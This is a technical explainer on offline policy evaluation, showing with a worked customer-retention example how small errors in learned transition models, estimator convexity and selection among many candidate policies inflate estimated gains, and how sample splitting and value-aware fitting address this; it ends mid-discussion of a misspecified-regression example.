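# How learned transition models inflate the estimated gains of a policy, and how to detect it

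## How a model fitted to logged data produces an estimated gain

Offline policy evaluation estimates how well a decision rule would perform, using records collected under a different rule. These records might be a hospital's charts of the patients its doctors treated, or a mail-order firm's data on whom it mailed and who then bought. One way to evaluate a new rule for treating or mailing is to fit a model of the patients or customers to the records, run the new rule in the model, and compare the outcome with what the old rule achieved. The difference is the estimated gain. It can be large even if the new rule changes nothing, as an example with two states can show.

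### A customer who is active or lost

The usual framework is the Markov decision process, a mathematical description of decisions taken in sequence. In each period the person or system is in some state, the decision-maker takes an action, a reward follows, and the next state has a probability that depends only on the present state and the action. A policy assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, define the value of a policy as the expected discounted sum of its rewards,

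V = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …],

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, fixes how much less a reward counts for each period of delay. The behaviour policy is the one that chose the actions in the log. The target policy is the one whose value the analyst wants to know without putting it into practice.

Now take a customer who is either active, which brings a reward of 1 per period, or lost, which brings 0 and is permanent. Let γ be 0.95. The firm can send its usual letter or a new one, and in truth the choice makes no difference: either letter keeps 90 per cent of active customers active into the next period. An active customer is then worth 1 now, plus the discounted value of an active customer if she stays, so V = 1 + 0.95 × 0.90 × V, and

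V = 1 / (1 − 0.95 × 0.90) = 6.90.

Every policy that chooses between the two letters has this value. The true gain from switching is zero.

Suppose, though, that the fitted model has 95 per cent in place of 90 for the new letter. The same formula gives 1 / (1 − 0.95 × 0.95) = 10.26, which is a claimed gain of 49 per cent from a letter that does nothing. The rewards are right, the arithmetic is right, and the model's figure for the usual letter is right. One probability is off by five points. (For a medical version, read "treatment" for "letter" and "patient" for "customer".)

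### From the log to a number

In practice, the analyst must first define the states. *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates* (Mannor, Simester and colleagues, 2007) uses the records of a catalogue firm that mailed its customers on 133 occasions over six years. It describes each of 1.72 million customers by the time since their last purchase, the number of items they had bought and the average price of those items. Each measure is divided into four levels, which gives 64 states. The action was to mail or not to mail, and the reward was the customer's spending in the period minus the cost of mailing.

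Counting comes next. For every state s and action a, the analyst counts how many logged periods had that pair, N(s,a), and how many of those led to state s′, N(s,a,s′). The estimated transition probability is the ratio

P̂(s′|s,a) = N(s,a,s′) / N(s,a),

and the estimated reward R̂ is the average reward over the same periods. Suppose the log follows 1,000 customers on the usual letter until the firm loses them. Between them they had 10,000 active periods, 9,000 of which led to another active period, so the count gives 90 per cent. The firm also tried the new letter on 40 other active customers for a single period, and 38 stayed, which gives 95 per cent. With a true rate of 90 per cent, a try of this size will keep 38 or more customers about 22 per cent of the time. Plain luck is enough to produce the false figure.

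When there are many states, most pairs of state and action never occur in the log, so the analyst uses regression instead of counting. Zhang, Paine and colleagues (2021), in *Autoregressive Dynamics Models for Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, trained neural networks to make the logged transitions as likely as possible. The networks take the present state and action and return a mean and a variance for the reward and for each component of the next state. Such a network returns a prediction for any state and action, including pairs that never occur in the log. Jiang and Li warn that the resulting bias is in general hard to quantify from the data. A longer log will not necessarily remove it. *A Tutorial* (2025), on the theory of learning from logged data, distinguishes random noise, which more data averages away, from the error that remains when a function class cannot represent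 the quantity it has to fit.

With the transition model in hand, the analyst weights the actions as the target policy would take them. This gives a matrix P̂ of probabilities from each state to each other state and a vector R̂ of expected rewards. The plug-in value, so called because the estimates go where the true quantities belong, is

V̂ = (I − γP̂)⁻¹R̂,

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse is the matrix counterpart of 1 / (1 − γp) and adds up the whole stream R̂ + γP̂R̂ + γ²P̂²R̂ and so on. For the new letter, P̂ has the rows (0.95, 0.05) and (0, 1), R̂ is (1, 0), and V̂ comes to 10.26 for an active customer and 0 for a lost one. Mannor and colleagues point out that V̂ is linear in R̂ but not in P̂, so that errors in the transition estimates bring bias as well as scatter, the more so with γ close to 1.

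Inverting such a matrix is infeasible for a robot arm with dozens of continuous measurements, so evaluators simulate large models instead. In the procedure Zhang and colleagues describe, the evaluator draws a starting state, lets the target policy choose an action, draws the next state and reward from the model, and adds the discounted reward to a running total. The evaluator continues choosing actions and drawing outcomes this way until the end of the horizon. Each simulated trajectory is called a rollout, and the estimate is the average total over many rollouts. Its standard error shrinks as the number of rollouts grows, but it measures only the noise of the simulation. *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (Buesing, Weber and colleagues, 2018) notes that any bias in the model passes through to the estimate. A million rollouts of the model with the false 95 per cent, for example, would give 10.26 to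 within about 0.01.

The last step is to subtract the behaviour policy's value, which the analyst can estimate by simulating that policy in the same model or by taking the average return in the log. Suppose the model is too optimistic about both letters by the same two points, with 92 per cent for each. Simulating both policies gives 7.94 twice, so the shared error cancels and the estimated gain is zero, which is correct in this case. Subtracting the logged 6.90 from the simulated 7.94 instead gives a gain of 15 per cent. Simulating both policies is safer in this respect, but it does not remove an error that affects only the new letter.

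### Why the comparison is lopsided

People often cannot test a new policy by running it, because doing so may be "expensive, risky, or unethical/illegal", as Jiang and Li put it. A catalogue costs only about 65 cents to mail, but earlier mailings influence later purchases, so a trial has to last long enough for the delayed effects to show. Robot trials take a lot of labour. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of the robot-control model OpenVLA in which 2,500 trials took 100 hours of human work. Ma, Wang and colleagues, like others, therefore train "world models", networks that predict what a robot's cameras will show after each action, and run the policy on those predictions.

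The analyst's two estimates are not equally well supported. The behaviour policy's value can be estimated without a model, by averaging the discounted returns in the log. This average is unbiased for the policy that produced the data, a textbook result restated in *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). In the example, the returns of the 1,000 customers who received the usual letter would give that policy's value to within about 0.3, with 95% confidence, so the analyst would quickly see that a model estimate of 10.26 was wrong.

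The new letter has no such average, since no customer has received it for more than one period. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, note the same asymmetry in their definition of the difference between a proposed and an observed policy, where the observed policy's term is computed directly from the observed trajectories, without a model of the environment. Neither term constrains the other. A model with 90 per cent for the usual letter and 95 for the new one reproduces the logged average exactly. More generally, *A Tutorial* points out that, without further assumptions or data, the return of one policy carries no information about the return of another.

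Errors in the unchecked term could raise or lower the estimate. In robotics, where researchers can run the same policies in a learned simulator and on real robots, recent comparisons suggest that simulators tend to overestimate performance. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compares two world models on three tasks with three policies and finds that both models made the tasks easier than they were in reality. This is thin evidence, with only five real runs for each policy on each task, but *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) also finds slightly higher scores in the simulator, on four tasks with 20 starting configurations each.

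*DreamTrue* (2026) gives the most detail, though it measures true success in a conventional physics simulator rather than in the real world. Across 24 combinations of policy, task and difficulty, the baseline models' predicted success rate followed the line 0.919x + 0.087, where x is the true rate. A policy that succeeds 10 per cent of the time is therefore predicted to succeed about 18 per cent of the time, and one that succeeds 90 per cent of the time about 91 per cent. The overestimate is largest for bad policies because the baseline models generated videos of completed tasks after failed grasps. Further training removed most of this difference between bad and good policies and cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, so inflation on this scale depends on the model and can be reduced.

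If a model scores every policy ten points too high and the baseline is an average of real outcomes, the claimed gain will also be ten points too high. *Interactive World Simulator* argues that its simulator's upward bias does little harm, since a policy that does much better than another in the simulator will probably do better in reality too. That is a fair defence if the task is to pick the best of several candidates, all simulated in the same model. Ma and colleagues likewise judge a world model chiefly by the correlation between simulated and real success rates, which can be perfect even when every simulated score is too high.

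### The average gain and the single episode

A claimed gain is an average over everyone the policy would apply to. Oberst and Sontag compare it to the average treatment effect that a medical trial estimates. It does not show whether a particular customer who left after receiving the firm's usual letter would have stayed if she had received the new one.

To answer that, the analyst needs a more detailed model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes one in which the next state is a fixed function of the present state, the action and a noise term that stands for everything else that happened. The analyst infers the noise from the recorded episode, then reruns the episode with the same noise and the target policy's actions.

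Data cannot determine what the function is. Suppose the noise u is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and a customer on the usual letter stays whenever u is below 0.9. A customer on the new letter might also stay whenever u is below 0.9, or she might stay whenever u is above 0.1. Both rules keep 90 per cent of customers. But under the first rule the new letter would have saved none of the customers the firm lost with the usual letter, while under the second it would have saved all of them but lost an equal number of others. Even a perfect randomised trial could not distinguish the two rules, because nobody sees the same customer in the same period with both letters.

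Oberst and Sontag consider a similar case with four possible next states and pick one function by adding an assumption they acknowledge is untestable. They aim only to find the individual patient records where the two policies differ most, so that doctors can review the charts. Buesing and colleagues show that, if the model is correct, such reconstructions average out to the ordinary value of the target policy. If the model is wrong, the individual reconstructions also contain the error. With the false 95 per cent, and a customer who stays after getting the new letter whenever u is below 0.95, it would seem that the new letter could have kept half of all lost customers.

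### Other estimators, and where a false 95 per cent comes from

Analysts often report the simulated value alongside estimates from other methods. For example, *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) evaluates treatment policies using rollouts in a model fitted to patient data, fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), and two methods based on importance sampling.

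Importance sampling averages the returns of the logged trajectories, weighting each return by the probability of the trajectory's actions under the target policy divided by their probability under the behaviour policy. It needs no transition model, but its estimates can vary widely when horizons are long, and Buesing and colleagues note that no amount of data will make it accurate if the target policy takes actions that the behaviour policy never took.

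Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019) introduced FQE in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*. It starts from an arbitrary guess at the value of each state and action, then repeatedly fits a new guess to the logged reward plus the discounted previous guess for the next state, with the target policy choosing the action there. FQE simulates no trajectories, but *Minimax-Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) proves that its estimate equals the plug-in value when the function class is linear. A table of counts is the simplest linear class, so FQE would also return 10.26 here.

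In the example, the wrong probability came from luck among 40 customers, but real logs can produce a false gain in other ways. A small error in a transition probability recurs in every later period, and the estimated value sums its effects. An analyst who searches many policies for the highest estimated value, and reports that estimate from the same data, has partly selected for luck. Staff may have chosen, for reasons the log does not record, to give the new action mainly to people who were going to stay anyway. The log may contain errors about a person's condition, or date an action before an event that actually came first. The target policy may also lead to states and actions outside the support of the data, where the model's predictions are guesses and an optimiser tends to select those that are too high.

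## How small transition errors become large gains

An error of five percentage points in the staying probability raised the customer's estimated value by 49 per cent because the plug-in calculation reuses that probability in every later period. The exact size of the effect can be derived for this example and for any model with a finite number of states.

### The simulation identity

Take one target policy, and suppose the analyst knows the rewards R, so that only the transition matrix can be wrong. The true value satisfies V = R + γPV, since a state is worth its reward now plus the discounted average value of the states that follow. The model's value satisfies the same equation with the model's matrix, V̂ = R + γP̂V̂. Subtract the first from the second, and add and subtract γPV̂ on the right:

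V̂ − V = γ(P̂ − P)V̂ + γP(V̂ − V).

Moving the last term to the left and inverting gives

V̂ − V = γ(I − γP)⁻¹(P̂ − P)V̂.

This is one form of the simulation lemma. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) derives it by following the error step by step along a trajectory. The term (P̂ − P)V̂ is the one-step error. For each state, it gives the amount by which the model overstates the average value of the next state, measured with the model's own values. The matrix (I − γP)⁻¹ holds the target policy's occupancy in the real environment. The effect of an error therefore depends on how often the target policy visits the state where it occurs and how much value the model gives to the states it wrongly predicts. An error in a state that the policy never reaches has no effect, and neither does one that shifts probability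 between two states of equal value.

In the example, the model moves five points of probability from lost, worth 0, to active, worth 10.26. The one-step error is 0.05 × 10.26 = 0.51. A customer who starts out active will spend 1/0.145 = 6.90 discounted periods in that state. Together with the discount factor this makes

0.95 × 0.05 × 10.26 / 0.145 = 3.36,

which is the whole difference between 10.26 and 6.90.

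*Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Local Misspecification* (Dong, Flet-Berliac and colleagues, 2023) starts from the reverse version of this identity, which uses the occupancy under the model and the value under the true dynamics: V̂ − V = γ(I − γP̂)⁻¹(P̂ − P)V. In the example, the error is then 0.95 × 0.05 × 6.90 / 0.0975, which is again 3.36. An analyst cannot compute the error from the log with either version, because both contain the true P, but both are useful for working out which errors could matter.

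The discount factor makes a large difference. Here is the same five-point error at four values of γ:

| Discount factor | True value | Model's value | False gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.82 | 1.90 | 5% |
| 0.90 | 5.26 | 6.90 | 31% |
| 0.95 | 6.90 | 10.26 | 49% |
| 0.99 | 9.17 | 16.81 | 83% |

As γ approaches 1, the false gain approaches 100 per cent. Without discounting, a customer's value is the expected number of active periods, which is 10 if a tenth of customers leave each period and 20 if a twentieth do. Predicting 95 per cent retention instead of 90 halves the estimated rate of loss, and that rate determines a customer's value when γ is close to 1.

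### The worst case

How bad can it get? Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states, whatever the state and action. No value can then exceed 1/(1 − γ), so the one-step error is at most δ/(1 − γ). The occupancies of all states add up to 1/(1 − γ). Multiplying these gives

|V̂ − V| ≤ γδ / (1 − γ)².

The bound grows with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 periods at γ = 0.95 and 100 at γ = 0.99. The horizon is squared because the model can make an error in any period, and each error can distort the estimated value of the periods that follow.

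For the five-point error at γ = 0.95, the bound is 19, while the actual error is 3.36. The bound assumes that the customer spends all 20 discounted periods where the model is wrong and that the wrongly predicted state is worth 20. The true figures are 6.90 periods and a value of 10.26. At γ = 0.99, the bound is 495, which is uninformative because no policy can be worth more than 100.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the looseness to the usual proof, which lets the model misplace a fresh δ of probability at every step until it has misplaced more than all of it. They track the overlap between the true and the predicted distribution instead. After t steps the two still share at least (1 − δ)ᵗ of their probability, which leads to

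|V̂ − V| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

when the rewards are right. This comes to 9.74 at γ = 0.95 and 83.2 at γ = 0.99.

Lobel and Parr prove that no smaller bound in terms of γ and δ alone can hold, using a case with the same structure as the customer example. One state gives a reward of 1 per period and the other gives none. In one version the rewarding state lasts for ever, and in the other a share δ moves to the unrewarded state each period. A model in which customers never leave, fitted for a firm that really loses 5 per cent of them per period, would therefore have an error equal to the bound, with an estimated value of 20 and a true value of 10.26. So even the improved bound allows large errors at high discount factors.

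Averaging the error over the states and actions that the target policy visits, as Dann and colleagues do, improves the bound again. For the new letter at γ = 0.95, this version gives 6.55. But computing it requires the target policy's true occupancy, which the analyst doesn't have.

### Predictions built on predictions

The error is small at first. After one period, the model predicts that 95 of every 100 customers are still active, but the true number is 90. After 13 periods, it predicts 51 and the true number is 25, a gap of 26 points. The gap then narrows because nearly all customers eventually leave, both in the model and in reality. Discounting and summing the gaps over all periods gives 3.36 again.

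In models with continuous states, errors also accumulate over a rollout. A one-step test starts each prediction from a state in the log, but in a rollout the model starts from its own last prediction, so any mistake becomes part of the input to the next step. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, show this in a small grid world where an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They add random noise to each predicted state and simulate the next step from the result. Errors in position accumulate until the simulated agent is in the wrong cell, and noise in the entry that records whether it holds the key eventually flips that entry.

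The planner in this experiment rounds positions to the nearest cell, so noise of less than half a cell did no harm, but the success rate collapsed above that level. Because of this threshold alone, a model can pass a test over a few steps and fail over many. Rollouts can also drift to states unlike any in the log, where the fitted predictions may be much less accurate than they were in the one-step test.

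### Luck that does not average out

More rollouts cannot remove an error in an estimated probability, but a second log might. If the error is due to chance, an estimate from the second log would have a different error, perhaps of the opposite sign, whereas a bias would recur.

Random errors partly cancel across states, but a shared bias does not. Suppose a policy divides its time evenly among 100 states whose estimates err independently and by similar amounts. To a first approximation, the total error is then about a tenth of what it would be if all the errors had the same size and sign.

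Random error in an estimated transition probability can inflate the estimated value on average, even when the probability estimate is unbiased. Suppose the estimate of the new letter's staying probability is equally likely to be 85 or 95 per cent, so that its average is the true 90. The estimated values are then 5.19 and 10.26, with an average of 7.73, while the true value is 6.90. The letter therefore appears to bring an average gain of 12 per cent. At γ = 0.99, the apparent gain is 26 per cent.

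The reason is that 1/(1 − γp) is convex in p, so overestimating p by five points adds 3.36 to the value, while underestimating it by five points subtracts only 1.70. The effect already appears over two periods. The model's probability that a customer stays for both is the square of the estimate. If the estimate is equally likely to be 0.85 or 0.95, that square averages 0.8125, a little above the true 0.81. Over ten periods, the average is 0.398 and the true probability is 0.349. If the analyst had a fresh, independent estimate for every period, the average of the products would be right. The bias arises because the plug-in calculation multiplies a single estimate by itself, repeating the same error in every period.

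The estimate from the trial with 40 customers has a standard error of 4.7 points, so it behaves much like the coin toss between 85 and 95. If the firm repeated the trial many times and computed a plug-in value from each, the values would average 7.68, which is 11 per cent too high. With 4,000 customers the excess would be about 0.1 per cent, because the bias is inversely proportional to the sample size.

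Simulating the behaviour policy in the same model does not cancel this bias. The usual letter has 10,000 periods of data, so its average excess is below 0.01, and nearly all of the new letter's excess remains in the estimated gain. In general, the action with less data is overestimated more. This holds when the state that repeats itself is a good one; if it were an illness with a reward of -1 per period, the same curvature would make the average estimate too low. Mannor and colleagues derived approximations for this bias and measured it for fixed policies in their catalogue data.

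### Equal errors, different gains

Analysts usually judge a transition model by its average one-step prediction error on held-out data, but this error is a poor guide to whether an estimated gain is right. If one model gives the new letter 95 per cent and another gives it 85, both are five points from the true 90 per cent and have the same expected squared error. Yet the first yields an estimated gain of 49 per cent and the second an estimated loss of 25 per cent, when the true gain is zero.

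Averaging the model's error over the log also hides how large the error is under the target policy. The log contains 10,040 active periods, and the new letter appears in 40 of them. A model that is right about the usual letter and five percentage points too high on the new one has an average absolute error of 0.02 points, which most people would consider excellent. The target policy sends the new letter every time, so under that policy the model is five points too high in every active period.

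The grid world of Wang, Fan and Huang shows that a model can make errors about things that don't affect the outcome. Six of the twelve components of its state matter to the task, such as the position of the key, and the other six are distractions, such as an object that moves at random. The researchers could therefore hold the total prediction error constant while moving it from one group to the other. With two models whose total errors differed by 1 per cent, the same planner reached the goal in 97 per cent of episodes with one and 37 per cent with the other. Across all 55 models in the study, the rank correlation with success was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for error on the relevant components.

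Which components are relevant depends on the task. When the experimenters changed the rules so that a coloured marker, previously a distraction, showed which of two goals was safe, the models' ranking reversed. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) concludes more generally that a model is accurate or inaccurate only relative to a declared set of policies, value functions and outcomes.

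This evidence is limited, partly because the study measured whether plans succeeded, and a model can lead to poor plans without overstating their value. The experimenters also knew which components were relevant because they had built the world. An analyst with a real log would have to estimate relevance from a learned model, and the experimenters reported a negative result when they tried this. Their measure also fails to rank models correctly when some have random errors and others have systematic ones, and the learned models in the study had systematic errors on rare events that decided the outcome.

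### Fitting the model to the value

If only (P̂ − P)V̂ matters, the analyst could train the model to make that term small instead of maximising the likelihood of the logged transitions. This method, called value-aware model learning, minimises the squared difference between the average next-state value under the model and under the real environment, averaged over the logged states and actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains that the model may then be wrong in ways that don't affect the value. A network trained to reproduce camera images, by contrast, uses capacity on every detail of the picture, including those that don't affect the value.

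Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, restate the basic guarantee that if the loss is zero for a value function V, one step of the value calculation applied to V gives the same result in the model as in reality. When V is the model's own V̂, the simulation identity then implies that if the loss is zero in every state the target policy reaches, V̂ equals the true value, even if many of the transition probabilities are wrong.

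But V̂ isn't available until there is a model. Some methods alternate between fitting the model to the current value estimate and updating that estimate. Others limit the model's error for every value function in some class. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes a convenient class, the functions whose value changes by at most C per unit of distance between states. The largest squared error over this class is C² times the square of the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move probability, on average, to turn the predicted distribution into the true one. This approach covers more value functions, but the model has to be accurate about more things. If the class contains all bounded functions, the criterion no longer depends on anything specific to value.

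A common shortcut for computing the loss also biases the model. The log usually contains one next state for each state and action, and the shortcut compares its value with that of a single next state drawn from the model. Voelcker and colleagues prove that this adds the variance of the model's predicted values to the loss, so training favours models with too little randomness, however much data there is.

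In the customer example, let v be the value of an active customer, held constant during the fit, and p the model's staying probability for the new letter. The squared difference is v² when only one of the simulated and real customers stays, and zero otherwise. If the true staying rate is 90 per cent, the average squared difference is v²(0.9 − 0.8p), which is smallest at p = 1. The fitted model would therefore predict that no customer ever leaves and value the customer at 20, a false gain of 190 per cent over the logged average.

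Voelcker and colleagues remove the flaw by taking several draws from the model, estimating the variance and subtracting it. In the example, this leaves v²(p − 0.9)² plus a constant, which is smallest at the correct value, p = 0.9. They tested the correction on 1,000 small random decision problems, using a fixed policy and models too simple to represent the true transitions. The corrected loss reliably gave the lowest error in value, lower than a likelihood fit, except where the environment was nearly deterministic. Results varied on harder simulated control tasks, where the correction clearly helped one common form of the loss with a humanoid but made less difference with a dog.

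### Fitting the model to the policy

Value-aware losses still average over the logged data, but the average in the identity is over the states and actions that the target policy visits. Policy-aware methods change how the data are weighted. *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (2026) mentions one that concentrates the model's accuracy where the policy gradient is large, that is, where small changes to the policy would most affect its value.

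Dann and colleagues go further and train a model for policies not yet chosen. They frame training as a game in which one player picks the policy with the largest gap between simulated and true value, and the other adjusts the model to shrink that gap. Searching over all policies takes a lot of computation, so they replace the first player with a critic, a network trained to tell real transitions from simulated ones. They prove that the value gap of every policy under consideration is at most a constant times the critic's loss, plus an allowance for the critic's own imperfections. The constant includes a factor κ, the largest ratio between how often any of those policies takes an action in a state and how often the data contain it. The target policy sends the new letter in every active period, but the log has it in only 40 of 10,040, so κ is at least 250 and the bound is too loose to be much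 use.

Their remedy is to collect more data. They show that solving a second decision problem in the real environment, with the model's one-step error as the reward, gives an upper bound on the largest value gap. A policy that does well in this problem reaches parts of the environment where the model is wrong, so its transitions are the ones to add to the training set.

On five simulated control tasks, this method cut the error in the most sensitive regions by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. In one task, a pendulum, the average error rose although the error in the sensitive regions more than halved. The comparison somewhat favors the new method because the likelihood fit had only the original data, which under-represented those regions. A second experiment is fairer because both methods collected a million steps in the real environment. Policies trained only in the new method's simulators came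 close to the best real return in all four tasks, while the baseline failed in three.

An analyst who has only a finished log and cannot run experiments can do none of this. Dann and colleagues suggest reweighting the existing data instead, but did not try it. Dong and colleagues work from a fixed log. They object to preparing for the worst case when no model in the class is right everywhere, because the fit becomes too cautious about policies that nobody would use. Their method considers pairs of a model and a policy, and requires each model to be accurate only where its paired policy goes. It penalizes a policy for visiting states and actions far more often than they appear in the log, so it gives a lower bound on the policy's value rather than an estimate. The method chose better policies than the worst-case approach in a simple linear system and did about as well as earlier bounds on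 standard control data sets.

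## Choosing and judging a policy on the same data

The new letter was a single candidate, picked in advance. More often, an analyst uses the fitted model to search for the policy with the highest estimated value, then reports that value as the forecast. That highest estimate is too high on average, even if each estimate on its own is unbiased.

### The best of several noisy estimates

If two actions are equally good, and the analyst's estimates of their values have independent normal errors with standard error σ, the analyst will overestimate the better-looking action by 0.56σ on average. This is because the larger of two estimates equals their average plus half the distance between them. The average is unbiased, but the difference has standard error √2σ, so half its absolute value averages σ/√π, or 0.56σ. With ten equally good actions, the average overestimate is 1.54σ.

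Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. A short proof in Ben-Haim (2019), *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, shows that it doesn't depend on normal errors. The chosen action's estimate is at least as high as the truly best action's, and its true value is no higher. So the chosen action's overestimate is at least as large as the error in the best action's estimate, and that error averages zero.

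Suppose the catalogue firm tries several new letters on 40 active customers each. All of them keep 90 per cent of customers, like the usual letter. The analyst puts the best-looking rate into the formula for a customer's value, with γ = 0.95 and a true value of 6.90:

| New letters tried | Average overestimate of the best-looking rate under normal errors, in standard errors | Average estimated value | False gain |
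|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7.68 | 11% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 9.12 | 32% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 11.19 | 62% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 12.86 | 86% |

The last two columns use the exact distribution for 40 customers. The 11 per cent in the first row comes from the convexity of the value formula and arises without any choice between policies. Selection adds the rest of the inflation.

The overestimate is largest when the alternatives are equally good. It is small when one action is far better than the others, because the analyst nearly always picks that action and its own estimate is unbiased, but the gap has to be quite large. With three alternatives whose true values are one standard error apart, the analyst picks the best one 73 per cent of the time and still overestimates the value of the choice by 0.54 standard errors on average. The 2006 article gave 0.22 for this case because of a simulation error, which the *Correction*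 (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixed. Ben-Haim's notes still reproduce the old table, so readers may see figures that make the bias seem to shrink faster than it does as the alternatives move apart.

Positively correlated errors weaken the effect. If the model overestimates all ten letters by the same amount, that shared error doesn't change which letter scores highest.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to mix each estimate with a prior expectation before choosing. Suppose 38 of 40 customers stay after receiving a new letter, and the analyst believes that the true retention rates for such letters vary around 90 per cent with a standard deviation of two points. The estimate then shrinks from 95 to 90.8 per cent, and the claimed gain falls from 49 to 5 per cent. With a prior standard deviation of five points, the estimate is 92.6 per cent and the gain is 21 per cent. The method removes the curse if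 the prior is right, but Ben-Haim objects that the analyst needs a source for the prior.

### A choice in every state

A policy contains a choice for every state, and in each state the optimiser can pick an option whose estimate is too high by chance. In a blog post also called *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman describes the one-period version, in which a decision-maker lands in one of several strata and chooses between two options there. Choosing the option with the higher estimate is sensible, but averaging those higher estimates over the strata overstates the value of the decision tree.

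Over many periods the overstatement adds up. Let every state have two equally good actions that lead to the same next states, and suppose only the rewards are uncertain, each with standard error σ. The optimised estimate in any state is too high by 0.56σ for the present choice, plus γ times the overstatement in the next state. Calling the total B,

B = 0.56σ + γB, so B = 0.56σ / (1 − γ).

At γ = 0.95, this is 11.3σ, and with ten actions per state it is 30.8σ.

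Optimising a policy also stops errors from cancelling across states as they do for a fixed policy. Suppose the analyst in the earlier example of 100 equally visited states compares only two policies, one that always takes the first action and one that always takes the second. The errors in each policy's value largely cancel, and picking the better-looking policy overstates its value by 1.13σ. Choosing the better-looking action separately in each state makes the overstatement ten times as large, because the analyst keeps the more favourable error every time.

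When the analyst also has to estimate the transitions, the search favours actions that the model wrongly predicts will lead to valuable states. The search measures the value of those states with V̂, which the same process has already inflated.

### What happened in the catalogue data

Mannor and colleagues measured the effect with the records of 1.72 million customers described earlier. These contain 164 million observations, each covering one customer in one mailing period. The average value across states under the firm's own policy was $28.54, with a discount factor of 0.98. They treated estimates from the full data as the truth and used them to measure the error in estimates from smaller samples.

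For the firm's own policy, which they held fixed, the bias was small. They split the data into 250 samples of about 657,000 observations and estimated the policy's value from each. The average estimate was $28.65, only 11 cents above the full-data figure, while the standard deviation was 97 cents. In samples of about 1.6 million observations, the average absolute bias was 0.42 per cent of the value and the standard deviation was 3.33 per cent. According to their analysis, the bias is smaller because it falls in inverse proportion to the sample size, while the standard deviation falls in inverse proportion to its square root. An earlier version of the paper, *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation* (Mannor, Simester and colleagues, 2004), concluded that correcting the bias for a fixed policy isn't worthwhile because the noise is so much larger.

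They also measured the bias for an optimised policy. They took a random part of the data as a calibration sample, fitted the model to it and computed the policy with the highest value in that model. Then they estimated this policy's value again with a model fitted to the rest of the data. With 1 per cent of the data for calibration, again about 1.6 million observations, the first estimate exceeded the second by about 6.3 per cent of $33.59, the value of the best policy in the full data. That is 15 times the bias for the fixed policy at the same sample size.

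An error of 6.3 per cent is large relative to the gain, which is what the firm wants to know. The best policy improves on the firm's own by $33.59 − $28.54 = $5.05, and 6.3 per cent of $33.59 is $2.12, so the overstatement is 42 per cent of the largest gain available. It is an even larger share of what the firm would actually have gained, since a policy optimised on a small sample falls short of the best one. This was a favourable case, with 64 states, two actions and an average of nearly 13,000 observations for each state-action pair.

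With 20 per cent of the data used for calibration, the overstatement averaged 1.59 per cent of the value. Twenty times the data reduced it by a factor of four, close to the square root of 20, so it fell much more slowly than a fixed policy's bias would. The $33.59 is also a maximum, computed from a model fitted to all the data, so it should be somewhat inflated too. If the overstatement kept falling at the same rate, this inflation would be a little over 20 cents, too little to change the conclusion.

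The overstatement stayed between 1.1 and 1.9 per cent of the value for discount factors from 0.5 to 0.991 and dropped to 0.4 per cent at 0.996. This roughly fits the simple model above for all but the longest horizons, since the value and the overstatement in that model are both proportional to 1/(1 − γ) and their ratio is therefore constant.

### Optimising on one sample and evaluating on another

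Mannor and colleagues recommend the procedure they used to measure the bias. The analyst splits the log into a calibration sample and a validation sample, and finds the optimal policy π from the first. The analyst then estimates the transitions and rewards from the second sample alone and reports the plug-in value of π under those estimates. These estimates also contain errors, but the errors did not influence the choice of π.

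In the example with ten letters, the firm would send the winning letter to 40 more customers and use only those customers' retention rate. The average false gain then drops from 86 per cent to 11 per cent, and this remainder is the convexity bias of a single letter. Mannor and colleagues' formulas for a fixed policy can correct for most of it and provide a confidence interval. Testing on new customers does not improve the chosen policy, however. At γ = 0.98, policies optimised on 20 per cent of the data were still worth 0.87 per cent less than the best one.

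The split has to keep related records together. The 2004 version assigned each customer's whole history to one segment, while the 2007 experiments sampled single observations, which ensured that the data met the Markov assumption. Real logs may not meet that assumption. If some customers are more loyal than their recorded state suggests, and each has periods in both samples, they can make an action look good in both.

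### Errors that both samples share

Splitting works because the errors in the two samples are independent. Mannor and colleagues point out that this holds when the model is estimated from counts, but fails when the analyst assumes a functional form, such as a linear or logistic regression. A wrong form produces the same error in both samples, so when the optimiser finds an action whose value the first model overestimates, the second model overestimates it too.

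*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an extreme example in which a treatment can have any intensity t between 0 and 1. The outcome rises linearly from 0 at t = 0 to its maximum at t₀, then falls linearly back to 0 at t = 1. The analyst has unlimited data with random intensities and fits a line through the origin, which has a slope of (1 + t₀)/2 times the maximum.

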